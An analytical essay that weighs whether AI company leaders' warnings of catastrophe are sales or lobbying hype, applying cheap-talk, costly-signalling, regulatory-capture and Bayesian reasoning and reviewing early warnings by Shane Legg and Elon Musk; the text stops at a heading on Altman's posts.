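# Are AI company leaders' warnings of catastrophe hype? The evidence for and against

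## The charge and the people who make it

Leaders of several of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence have said publicly that it could kill everyone. They say this while raising money to build more of it and selling it to offices, schools and governments. Manufacturers do not usually talk this way about their products, and many commentators have concluded that AI company leaders warn of catastrophe because the warnings serve their companies. This hype explanation is a claim about the leaders' motives, and it could be right or wrong whether or not AI is dangerous.

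The leaders who give these warnings mostly run frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Elon Musk's xAI (the maker of Grok) competes with them. Most of these labs aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and the warnings are chiefly about such systems. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad routes to disaster. People could turn a very powerful AI into a weapon, for instance by having it design a pathogen, or they could lose control of the AI itself.

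### What the leaders have said

The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. Its signatories called "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did hundreds of academics and engineers. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington who counted some of the signatories as friends, asked in Undark that year why Dr. Frankenstein was the one holding the pitchfork, meaning why the people building AI were the ones warning against it.

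Executives also give odds. A person's p(doom) is the probability they put on AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Musk kept his at 10% to 20% in an interview with The Economist in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026). Amodei's figure, which he gave in 2025 and which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* recalls, is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These numbers do not measure quite the same thing. Some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, as Scribner points out, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, and no scientific method exists for arriving at one. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who offers such an estimate is just making a wild guess. (Some AI executives dismiss the danger altogether.)

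In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains why he builds the technology he warns about. He writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast would be reckless, and that Anthropic has looked for a middle way. He says the company's public work on risk and its support for regulation have got it "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry comes to shape the rules meant to restrain it.

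### Three versions of the hype explanation

The sales version of the charge is that warnings make the product look powerful to customers, investors and recruits. Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, sums up the pitch in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." Serazio argues that because AI costs an enormous amount to build and its business model is still speculative, the investment will pay off only if people let the technology into nearly everything they do. They will do that only for something extraordinary, and nothing seems more extraordinary than a machine able to end the species.

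He has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and they fit his argument a little awkwardly. Their themes include efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and the advertisers sell convenience, such as help with book clubs and children's fan letters. If warnings of doom help sell anything, they probably do so with investors and recruits rather than television viewers.

The idea predates the current alarm. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes an earlier LA Times piece in which Brian Merchant wrote that OpenAI need not worry about scaring off customers when "fearsome power" is what it has to sell. Joseph Bernstein had made a similar point about social media, arguing that people who blamed the data firm Cambridge Analytica for Brexit were unintentionally supporting Facebook's sales pitch. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech named this kind of criticism criti-hype, which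 he defined as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Critics fall into it when they accept the makers' account of what a technology can do and object only to the consequences.

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies Vinsel's word to the makers themselves. He wrote the article after two Anthropic researchers, one of whom was resigning, warned of human extinction in September 2026. Seymour argues that insiders who give such warnings are telling the world that their own work matters more than any other and deserves unprecedented investment. He sees even the usual defence as part of the pitch, because it makes the danger a reason for conscientious people to build the machine before worse people do. He also disputes the extinction argument itself, writing that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. In his view, researchers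 ascribe goals to the model because doing so helps them predict its output, and the extinction argument then treats those goals as real causes that can produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls this style of publicity "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he criticises an Anthropic report on AI that improves itself beyond human control. He asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a slick report, with animated graphics, on its concern that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. The reference to less cautious carmakers shows that he has heard Amodei's defence and regards it as an excuse. He argues that if the companies believe what they say, they should stop at once and spend everything they have on stopping their rivals, and if they don't, they are frightening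 millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. Only the second half of this argument is a charge of hype, because the first accuses the companies of recklessness, and they could be reckless while being entirely honest about the danger.

The regulation version of the charge is that leaders warn of catastrophe to sway legislators, either to bring in rules that favour their own company or to put off rules that would bind it. Andrew Ng, who helped to found Google's Brain research team, put the first motive at the top of a list of incentives in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He argued that companies that train large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those who release open models, which anyone may download and run. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. He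 wrote on X that the company was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and he blamed it for a rush of state legislation that hurt start-ups. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a personal newsletter, says the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", and sees the same purpose in Amodei's proposal to slow the frontier down.

Warnings might also help a company to escape rules. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) list two regulatory benefits that technology firms can gain from talk of extinction. One is red tape that locks in the advantages of large companies. The other, which is subtler, is that a firm appears to ask for regulation while steering it away from the lesser technologies it already sells. Calo thought it telling that Altman signed the extinction statement and also warned the European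 Union that OpenAI would leave if its rules became too burdensome. The two benefits fit together less easily than critics sometimes assume, because a company that wants costly licensing to keep out rivals needs strict law soon, while one that wants to be left alone needs law that is vague, distant and about something other than its current products.

The last possibility overlaps with the distraction version, in which talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI does now. Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making, makes this argument most fully in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He begins with the tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research instead of fighting the findings on smoking.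 Most industries copied them. Even nuclear power companies, which had a real catastrophe to worry about, always played it down. AI executives, he argues, found a new method, filling the discussion with dangers that have not happened.

His evidence is mainly a chronology. In the spring of 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a broad law on AI, and were talking about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. Musk and other executives then called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. By September the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of the extinction statement and praising the voluntary rules that the industry had designed in the United States. Some months later she pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril adds that Musk had used the trick before, promoting his hyperloop in 2013 to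 stop a high-speed railway in California. The sequence is only suggestive, because Kayser-Bril produces no document or witness to show that the executives had the AI Act in mind. He thinks it more likely that they gradually realized the story worked than that they had a secret plan. He also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, but a nonprofit published it.

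Calo's account of the distraction doesn't depend on companies having planned it. He argues that calling attention to a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than repairing biased systems, protecting privacy or cutting energy use, and that a programme to "mitigate the risk of extinction" might amount to some white papers and a few workshops. He answers the objection that governments can attend to both kinds of harm by saying that money and attention are finite and that the signatories themselves chose the word "priority". But Bristow and colleagues say researchers disagree about whether the two concerns compete in practice, and they recommend measuring it.

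### Critics who agree on little else

The charge comes from more than one political camp. Sacks, who served a Republican White House that wanted few rules for AI, complained that the warnings were producing too much law. Jacobin, which also makes the charge, is a socialist magazine. Ng says he strongly supports the AI community and open source. AlgorithmWatch presses for tighter control of the industry, and Kayser-Bril complained that the warnings had produced too little law.

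The critics also disagree about the technology. Seymour thinks a language model is a fixed function with nothing going on inside it. Newport expects very useful, perhaps revolutionary, products. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real. The left is divided too. Eight days before it ran Seymour's essay, Jacobin published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats the existential risks as real and as a reason to challenge the industry's concentrated power. So a person can distrust the companies completely and still think their warnings are correct.

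### Sincerity, profit and truth

Much of the debate conflates three questions: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the speaker profits from it, and whether it is true. Nearly all the critics agree that the speaker profits, but they disagree on the other two questions.

| Critic | Do the speakers believe it? | Is the danger real? |
|---|---|---|
| Serazio | Beside the point: it helps to sell AI "intentional or not" | It can be |
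| Seymour in Jacobin | Yes, the researchers he discusses speak in good faith | No, a fantasy |
| Newport | Leaves it open and condemns them either way | No, useful AI need not carry it |
| Kayser-Bril | Doubtful: he calls the strategy duplicitous | Owes more to films than to facts |
| Ng in The Batch | Hard to guess for any particular person | No, closer to science fiction |
| Calo in Undark | Mostly yes | The risk is low |

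Whether a warning makes money, whether the speaker believes it and whether it is true are separate questions. A locksmith who warns of burglars profits from the warning, but may well believe it and may be right. Serazio makes the same point about AI. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, had insisted that his colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replied that the risks can be real and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar share offering, so a warning can be both alarm and advertising. This makes the sales argument harder to refute than it first looks, because proof that Amodei is afraid would not disprove it. It also makes the argument weaker as an accusation, since it doesn't require anyone to have been dishonest.

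Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, takes a similar position on Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that his company was winning the race he proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion note, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, which is a reason to give others the power to regulate, whatever Amodei feels. Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* distinguishes people who may have come to fear extinction in good faith from others with different intentions who exploit them.

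Sincerity also comes in degrees. Ng has watched people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention and praise for them, and grow more alarmist over time. The wish to stay consistent with their earlier statements then keeps them going. Such people hold a convenient belief, sincere but shaped by their interests, and they would probably pass any test of honesty an interviewer could set.

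Several of the critics make a somewhat different claim from the hype explanation. Serazio and Bristow and colleagues say that the warnings help the companies, whatever the speakers intended. Sacks, Trent and, more cautiously, Kayser-Bril allege that the speakers intend this benefit. Calo takes a position in between. He thinks most of the signatories are sincere but is almost certain that market forces helped to move them. Critics often offer the benefit as proof of the motive, though the benefit is much easier to establish. A leader who would have given the same warning with nothing to gain is not giving it for the company's sake, even if the company benefits.

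## What each version of the charge predicts

A warning of catastrophe sounds the same whatever the speaker's reasons for giving it. Anyone testing the hype explanation therefore needs evidence that would differ depending on those reasons, and has to say beforehand how it would differ.

### Three explanations of the same warning

Under deliberate exaggeration, leaders claim more danger than they believe in because the claim helps the company. Under convenient belief, they mean what they say, but their interests have shaped what they believe. Under sincere belief, their view happens to help the company, but they reached it for unrelated reasons and would hold it if they worked in another industry. The hype explanation is true in the first case, partly true in the second and false in the third.

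### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing just by making it, whether it is true or false. The classic analysis is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, a sender who knows something that a receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. When the two want somewhat different things, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, talk becomes more informative as the two sides' interests grow more alike.

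Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the danger from AI lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public takes as much precaution as it thinks the danger warrants, and a lab's leader always wants 0.1 more than that. The leader cannot credibly report a danger of 0.42, because listeners would subtract something for exaggeration and the leader would then add more. The leader can credibly send at most two messages, "low" for any danger below 0.3 and "high" for any danger above it. The public responds to "low" as if the danger were 0.15, the middle of that range, and to "high" as if it were 0.65. A leader who knows the danger is exactly 0.3 wants precaution of 0.4, which is midway between those two responses, and so has no reason to prefer either message. The leader does better by saying "low" if the danger is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. If the leader wants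 at least 0.25 more precaution than the public does, the public can learn nothing from either message.

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* describe two extreme cases. A speaker can reveal everything to a listener who wants the same thing, but if their interests are exactly opposed, neither gains more from the talk than from babbling. A leader who wanted as much alarm as possible, whatever the facts, would always give the same warning, so the public would learn nothing from it.

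So a leader's remark on a podcast that AI could kill everyone does little to separate the three explanations, since all three kinds of leader might make it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to situations in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. The podcast remark is near the cheap-talk end. A prospectus, the document a company files with the securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, is nearer the other end because false statements in it can lead to lawsuits.

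### Actions that cost something

Actions can be better evidence than words, but only if they are harder for people who lack the quality the actions are meant to show. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) modeled this for employers who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. In his example, less able workers produce 1 and more able workers produce 2, and a unit of education costs less able workers 1 and more able workers 0.5.

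Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less able worker who studied that long would end up with 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get without studying. An able worker would end up with 1.25, which is more. Only the able workers therefore get the education, and employers find that their belief about education was correct. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same effect. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice, and employers could not use a diploma to identify the able workers.

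A costly signal of belief in AI danger is an action that someone without the belief would lose too much by taking, which makes it evidence of the belief. The amount a lab spends is a poor guide. A lab might spend a great deal on safety research and recover the money through its reputation, its recruits and customers who want a reliable product, in which case a lab that didn't believe in the danger would spend it too. Permanently giving up a profitable product would be stronger evidence, particularly if the lab told nobody. Spence points out that people who acquire an education need not think of themselves as signalling, and the same could be true of a lab that delays a model simply because its staff are worried.

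He also separates signals, which people can change, from indices, which they cannot. A blog post from 2015 is rather like an index today, since its author cannot go back and write a different one. But the author chose what to write at the time, and may already have been hoping to start a company.

### When an industry wants rules

The regulation version draws on the argument that companies often want the rules they appear to suffer under. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. A cash subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it, so an industry with political power will usually prefer that the state keep newcomers out. When Stigler wrote, the board that regulated American airlines had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. People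 usually cite his article for regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it.

Stigler's study of truck weight limits is a useful model for testing the charge against AI companies, because he inferred the influence of interests from the rules themselves. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. The respectable reason was damage to roads. Stigler compared the limits across 48 states and found that they were looser where the roads were better, but also where farmers owned many trucks. They were tighter where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks competed best. Together these three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. Road wear can't explain why Texas and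 Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railway station but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railway.

For AI, the equivalent question is who would pay most under the specific rule a lab supports. The answer may not establish the lab's motive. A critique in ProMarket lists Stigler's most famous line as an overclaim. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports a softer version of the theory from the economist Sam Peltzman, who accepts that rules can improve health or safety and still favour big companies. Large firms, for example, can more easily afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective. A lab that supports compulsory safety testing might want safer AI, fewer competitors or both.

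An industry that asks for rules also may not get the ones it wants. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%. Stigler explained that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. A frontier lab that frightens legislators into acting could likewise end up with a law that binds companies its size but exempts its smaller rivals.

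Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win public support. In 1976 Yandle went to work for a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, and was surprised that some people from the affected industries feared he would get rid of costly rules. He concluded that a rule often has two sets of supporters. Baptists want bars to close on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers want the same law because it shuts their competitors for the day, but the public hears only the moral argument.

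The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, applied this to AI, using Prohibition as his example instead of Sunday closing. His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competition. He thinks the bootleggers generally win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after which the biggest American banks grew bigger.

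Yandle's theory explains who supports a law, not whether any particular supporter is sincere or whether drink is harmful. Andreessen accepts that the Baptists can be sincere and even right. The comparison is harder to apply to AI than to alcohol, because a lab's leader may be both Baptist and bootlegger. The test of which motive matters more is whether the leader supports a rule that the Baptists want but that would hurt the leader's company more than its rivals.

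Andreessen also has an interest. His firm invests in start-ups, and a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* describes the firm's political programme as a way to give new entrepreneurs a chance against established companies. If self-interest can lead the labs' leaders to believe in danger, it can also lead an investor in their would-be competitors to disbelieve in it.

### The predictions

These ideas give the three explanations different consequences, at least on paper.

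| Evidence | Deliberate exaggeration | Convenient belief | Sincere belief that happens to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements before the company existed | None, or much milder ones | Weaker or vaguer fears, which grow with the speaker's stake | Much the same warning, from people with little to gain |
| Timing | Warnings bunch before fundraising, launches and votes | Slow drift towards whatever suits the company, with less bunching | Warnings follow technical developments, including at awkward moments |
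| Rivals' behaviour | Rivals with similar products copy a pitch that works | Each leader believes what suits that company's business | Leaders differ according to views they already held |
| Lobbying | Support for rules that hurt rivals more, resistance to the rest | Support for rules in general, honest objections to those that bind | Support for some rules that cost the company more than its rivals |
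| Private papers | Doubts about the danger, or talk of warnings as a tactic | The same fear, with reasoning that keeps ending where the company wanted to go | The same fear, even where it is unwelcome |
| Legal filings | Danger absent or in stock phrases | Danger present but softened | Danger stated about as plainly as in speeches |
| Costly actions | Only those that pay for themselves | Real sacrifices that stop short of the main business | Some sacrifices that a person without the belief would refuse |

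Some rows are more useful than others. Companies' lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so mentioning catastrophe in a filing is weak evidence of sincerity, but omitting it would be fairly strong evidence against it. Private papers could quickly reveal deliberate exaggeration, but outsiders rarely see them. They would be much less useful for detecting a convenient belief, because a leader who holds one would express it in private too. The best evidence of convenient belief would be a leader's estimate of the danger changing each time the company's interests change, and always in the profitable direction. That pattern would support the charge even if the leader sincerely believed each estimate.

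The predictions in the timing row depend on the audience. Warnings meant to attract investors should come before a funding round, and warnings meant to win a licensing law should come while legislators are drafting it. Under the distraction version, warnings should come when a law on some present harm is close to passing.

That version also predicts that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) broke this claim into steps and found most of them poorly supported. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so the paper is not entirely disinterested. It found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the rise in AI investment, and considered ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the talk and the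 investment. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar present harms but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, which is the reverse of what a successful distraction would produce. These findings count against the claim that the distraction works, but an executive could still have tried it and failed. Swoboda and colleagues think trying it would be risky, since frightened voters may ask for more regulation straight away.

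They also observe, as Kayser-Bril does, that executives in industries such as tobacco typically played risks down. Companies usually say what suits them, which favours the hype explanation, but in the past reassurance has suited them.

### Weighing the evidence

No single row in the table is likely to settle the matter, so the evidence has to be combined. The standard tool for this is Bayes' rule, which states how far a new piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

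**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) describes it as a natural measure of how informative the evidence is. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it should not change our view of them.

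Here is an example with purely illustrative numbers. It compares deliberate exaggeration with sincere belief and leaves convenient belief aside, because odds compare two hypotheses at a time. Someone begins undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. They then learn that a leader's warnings bunch before funding rounds. They think there was a 40% chance of seeing this from an exaggerator and a 10% chance from a sincere leader, so the ratio is 4. Next they learn that the leader gave similar warnings before the company existed. They put the chance of that at 30% for an exaggerator and 60% for a sincere leader, a ratio of 0.5. The calculation is

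1 × 4 × 0.5 = 2

The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of exaggeration, which is a probability of about 67%.

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that if the hypothesis is true, learning the first piece makes the second no more or less likely. Suppose a critic adds that the warnings also bunch before product launches, and multiplies the odds by another 4. The odds rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But if the company always raises money in the weeks around a launch, the critic has counted the same bunching twice. The first fact makes the second likely under either hypothesis, so the second's ratio might be only 1.1, which gives odds of 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%.

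Defenders can make the same mistake. If they find early warnings from five founders of the company and count each as a separate 0.5, combining these with the original 4 lowers the odds to 1 to 8, or 11%. But if the five were friends who took the idea from the same book, their statements are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, and the probability should have stayed near 67%. Much of the evidence about AI companies has this problem. The leaders know one another, many have worked together, and a single event can set off a funding round, a bill and a warning in the same month. Their belief in powerful AI may also have led them both to start companies and to issue warnings.

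### Arguing from motive to danger

Some people reason that because AI company leaders profit from saying AI is dangerous, it is safe. This is a case of the genetic fallacy, which Erol's *Genetic Fallacy* describes as confusing an account of where a belief came from with its justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives an example of a closely related error, in which factory owners produce studies showing that their pollution is within the legal limits, and people reject the studies as self-serving even though they may be sound.

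*Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, makes this point in support of a book which argues that rushing ahead with AI will probably kill everyone. The page argues that whether executives are drumming up excitement or posing as the good guys has no bearing on how very capable machines would behave, and that people have to study the machines to find that out.

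That is right about the machines, but most people cannot study them and have to rely on what others tell them, so for them the speaker's interest does matter. Cook writes in *Bad logic, but good statistics* that an unreliable source doesn't make a statement false but does make it more likely to be false. Bayes' rule shows how large the effect should be. Hahn and colleagues treat a report as depending on both the facts and the reporter's reliability, so an unreliable reporter brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

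A listener who thinks the danger has a 50% chance of being real could hear a warning from one of three imaginary speakers. The first is an expert with nothing to gain, who would warn with 80% probability if the danger were real and 20% if it were not. This warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so the listener should raise the estimate to 80%. The second runs an AI company and would warn with 90% probability if the danger were real and 60% if it were not. That warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so the listener should raise the estimate only to 60%. The third would warn in any circumstances, so the listener should stay at 50%.

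The third speaker is entirely self-interested, yet the listener has still gained no reason to think AI is safe. Someone who discounts a warning completely is left with whatever they believed before they heard it. A warning would be evidence against the danger only if leaders were more likely to give it when the danger was unreal than when it was real, and hardly any critic argues that. But if warnings turn out to lose a company money, they deserve more weight than the same words from someone with nothing at stake.

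A listener can avoid much of the problem by asking people who don't run AI companies. If Anyone Builds It lists academics, members of Congress and the late Pope among those who have voiced concern. Andreessen would disqualify many of the experts too, because he thinks anyone who receives a salary or grant to worry about AI is probably a bootlegger. Applied evenly, that rule would exclude most informed people on every side, because most people who know a lot about AI earn their living from it.

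### Would real believers stop?

The other common argument is that people who truly thought their product might kill everyone would stop making it. Newport's essay, described in the last section, makes the point as a moral demand, and Andreessen advises people to watch the builders' actions and ignore their words. As a test of sincerity, the argument is that the leaders have not stopped, so they do not believe the warning. The logic is valid, so the conclusion depends on whether leaders who believed the warning would in fact stop.

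History gives some reason to doubt the premise, since people often go on doing profitable things that they believe to be harmful. A reader commenting on Newport's post pointed to the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew that their business posed grave risks and carried on. Another reader correctly replied that those companies hid the danger while the AI companies advertise it, but this difference does not make the premise sound.

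The leaders answer that others would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. Suppose three labs are equally likely to build AGI first, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful lab does so and 20% if either of the other two does. The overall risk is then the average of the three figures, about 17%. If the careful lab drops out, the risk rises to 20%. On these invented figures, someone who fears catastrophe could sensibly stay in the race.

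Suppose instead that the careful lab's presence makes every lab hurry and adds five percentage points to each one's risk. The overall risk is then about 22%, and the careful lab would do better to leave. So the reply assumes that the other labs would reach the same point without much delay, that this lab really is safer than they are, and that it doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit. It also assumes that the lab's leaders have no better use for their position. A chief executive who shut down a leading AI company and publicly explained why might do more to bring about a general halt than one who kept building and gave interviews. Such a shutdown is roughly what Newport wants from the companies.

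All of these assumptions are open to dispute, and every lab has a reason to accept them. If the leaders of all three labs think theirs is the most careful, all three will build, and at most one can be right. "Others would do it anyway" is then true for each lab largely because the other two are saying it, so a leader who believed it because it was convenient would still find it convincing.

The leaders could still be sincere if these assumptions were false, as long as they believed them. Frightened people who rejected the reply would mostly never have founded a lab, or would have left it, so those still in charge are people who would keep building whether or not they were sincere. If a lab head who exaggerates is certain to continue and a sincere one is 80% likely to, the likelihood ratio is 1.25 in favour of exaggeration. That would raise a 50% estimate that a leader is exaggerating to about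 56%. The argument that real believers would stop is therefore fairly weak evidence of insincerity, and it is no evidence that AI is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes that second kind of inference as a fallacy, with the example of a neighbour who recommends exercise but never does any.

### When nothing could count against the charge

Critics can dismiss a leader's warning that AI may kill everyone as a boast about the product's power, and the same leader's claim that AI is under control as the usual corporate reassurance. Either reading may be correct on a given occasion, but someone who accepts both in advance is not testing the charge of hype, because either statement would count as support for it.

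By the rules of probability, if a warning is evidence for the charge, the lack of a warning must be evidence against it, whatever numbers one chooses. Suppose that in a given year an exaggerator would warn with 80% probability and an honest leader with 40%, and that each would otherwise reassure. A warning then favours exaggeration by 2 to 1. Reassurance favours honesty by 3 to 1, because the honest leader would reassure 60% of the time and the exaggerator only 20%.

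Newport asks the labs to behave like ordinary consumer companies and affirm that they have no intention of causing existential damage, but people learned to distrust that kind of assurance from tobacco firms. This doesn't refute his argument, because he is making a moral claim. For the same reason, his argument can't be used as evidence of whether the labs believe their warnings.

A critic can make the charge testable by being more specific. Warnings may well suit a lab seeking investment while reassurance suits one selling software to banks, and a critic who says so before looking at the record has made a prediction that could fail. Andreessen's question to people who fear AI, "What would falsify the hypothesis?", applies equally to people who think the fear is a sales technique.

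The leaders' defenders should also have to say what would change their minds. A lab that raises billions can say it needs the money to stay at the frontier, where it can do some good. If it opposes a safety bill, it can say the bill was badly drafted, and if it releases a model early, it can say a less careful rival was about to release one. Any of these excuses may be true, but defenders who accept them all should name something a lab could do that would persuade them its leaders were acting in bad faith.

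## Warnings made before the companies existed

Several AI company leaders said a good deal about catastrophe before they had companies to promote. If their warnings were hype, they should have said little about it then. How strongly this counts against the hype explanation depends on what each of them was doing at the time.

| Statement | Speaker's position then | Distance from the company |
|---|---|---|
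| Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, June 2008 | Student at a Swiss research institute | About two years before he co-founded DeepMind |
| Legg's emailed interview, 2011 | Co-founder of DeepMind | About a year after it started, and before Google bought it |
| Elon Musk's public remarks, August and October 2014 | Head of Tesla and SpaceX | Over a year before OpenAI, more than eight years before xAI |
| Sam Altman's blog posts, early 2015 | Head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator | About three months before he proposed an AI lab to Musk, and ten before OpenAI's launch |
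| Dario Amodei's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, June 2016 | Researcher at Google | The year he joined OpenAI, more than four years before Anthropic |

### Legg before and after DeepMind

*Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) is mostly mathematics about an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. In the last chapter, Legg asks whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. He argues that people dominate the earth through intelligence, so a machine that greatly surpassed them would be a source of enormous power and could bring either unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He thought even a small chance of such machines in the foreseeable future was reason to prepare, because moral thinking tends to lag behind technology and waiting until the machines looked likely would be too late. He doesn't mention extinction in this passage or give any odds.

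Legg had very little to gain by writing this. He observed that academics generally avoided the subject, and he later told TIME that many people found talk of AGI and its risks "completely bonkers". He was still raising the question in October 2009, when he was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London. The outline of a talk he gave that month ends with "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?" (dw2, 2009). DeepMind was founded at most about a year later, so the talk is slightly weaker evidence than the thesis.

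The 2011 interview is much more explicit. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked about human extinction, he put the chance of it happening within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The interview can't count as a warning from somebody without a company, because Legg was already a founder. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* places it a year after DeepMind was formed.

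The interview was an odd way to seek publicity, though. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) records that a blogger named Alexander Kruel emailed a standard list of questions to many researchers and told them he was not a journalist and represented no publication. Kruel introduced Legg by his thesis and a $10,000 prize, and did not mention DeepMind. Legg also said that wider awareness of the risk might do harm as well as good, because large companies or governments could secretly panic and start an arms race. He would have had little reason to add this if he were trying to promote alarm.

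Between 2008 and 2011 Legg went from describing a vague nightmare to giving a numerical chance of extinction. The change is probably explained by Kruel asking him for a probability, which his thesis examiners had not done, although Legg also co-founded DeepMind in that period and a convenient belief might have changed in the same way. The later interview does show that he was willing to talk about extinction while running an AI company. He told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its dangers with people to "see how they react", because he valued those who could think comfortably beyond the state of the art. If he did this with possible recruits, his warnings benefited DeepMind by helping it choose staff, though critics usually have other benefits in mind.

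### Musk in 2014

In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably our biggest existential threat, and compared developing it to summoning a demon. He then gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers. This was a large sum for the field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of two of the main research institutes at about $1 million each.

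Musk could easily afford $10 million, so the gift is a weak signal by Spence's standard. Still, it is hard to see what the warnings would have helped him sell. Tesla was developing automated driving and needed the public to trust it. At least one other executive thought the warnings were bad for business. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an article by Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, recounts a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* in which Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down the warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg was afraid lawmakers would come to think that companies like Facebook were going to harm the world.

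Musk's remarks are good evidence of what he believed in 2014, when he had no AI lab to promote. They are less useful for judging what he has said since he started two AI labs.

### Altman's posts and his email to Musk

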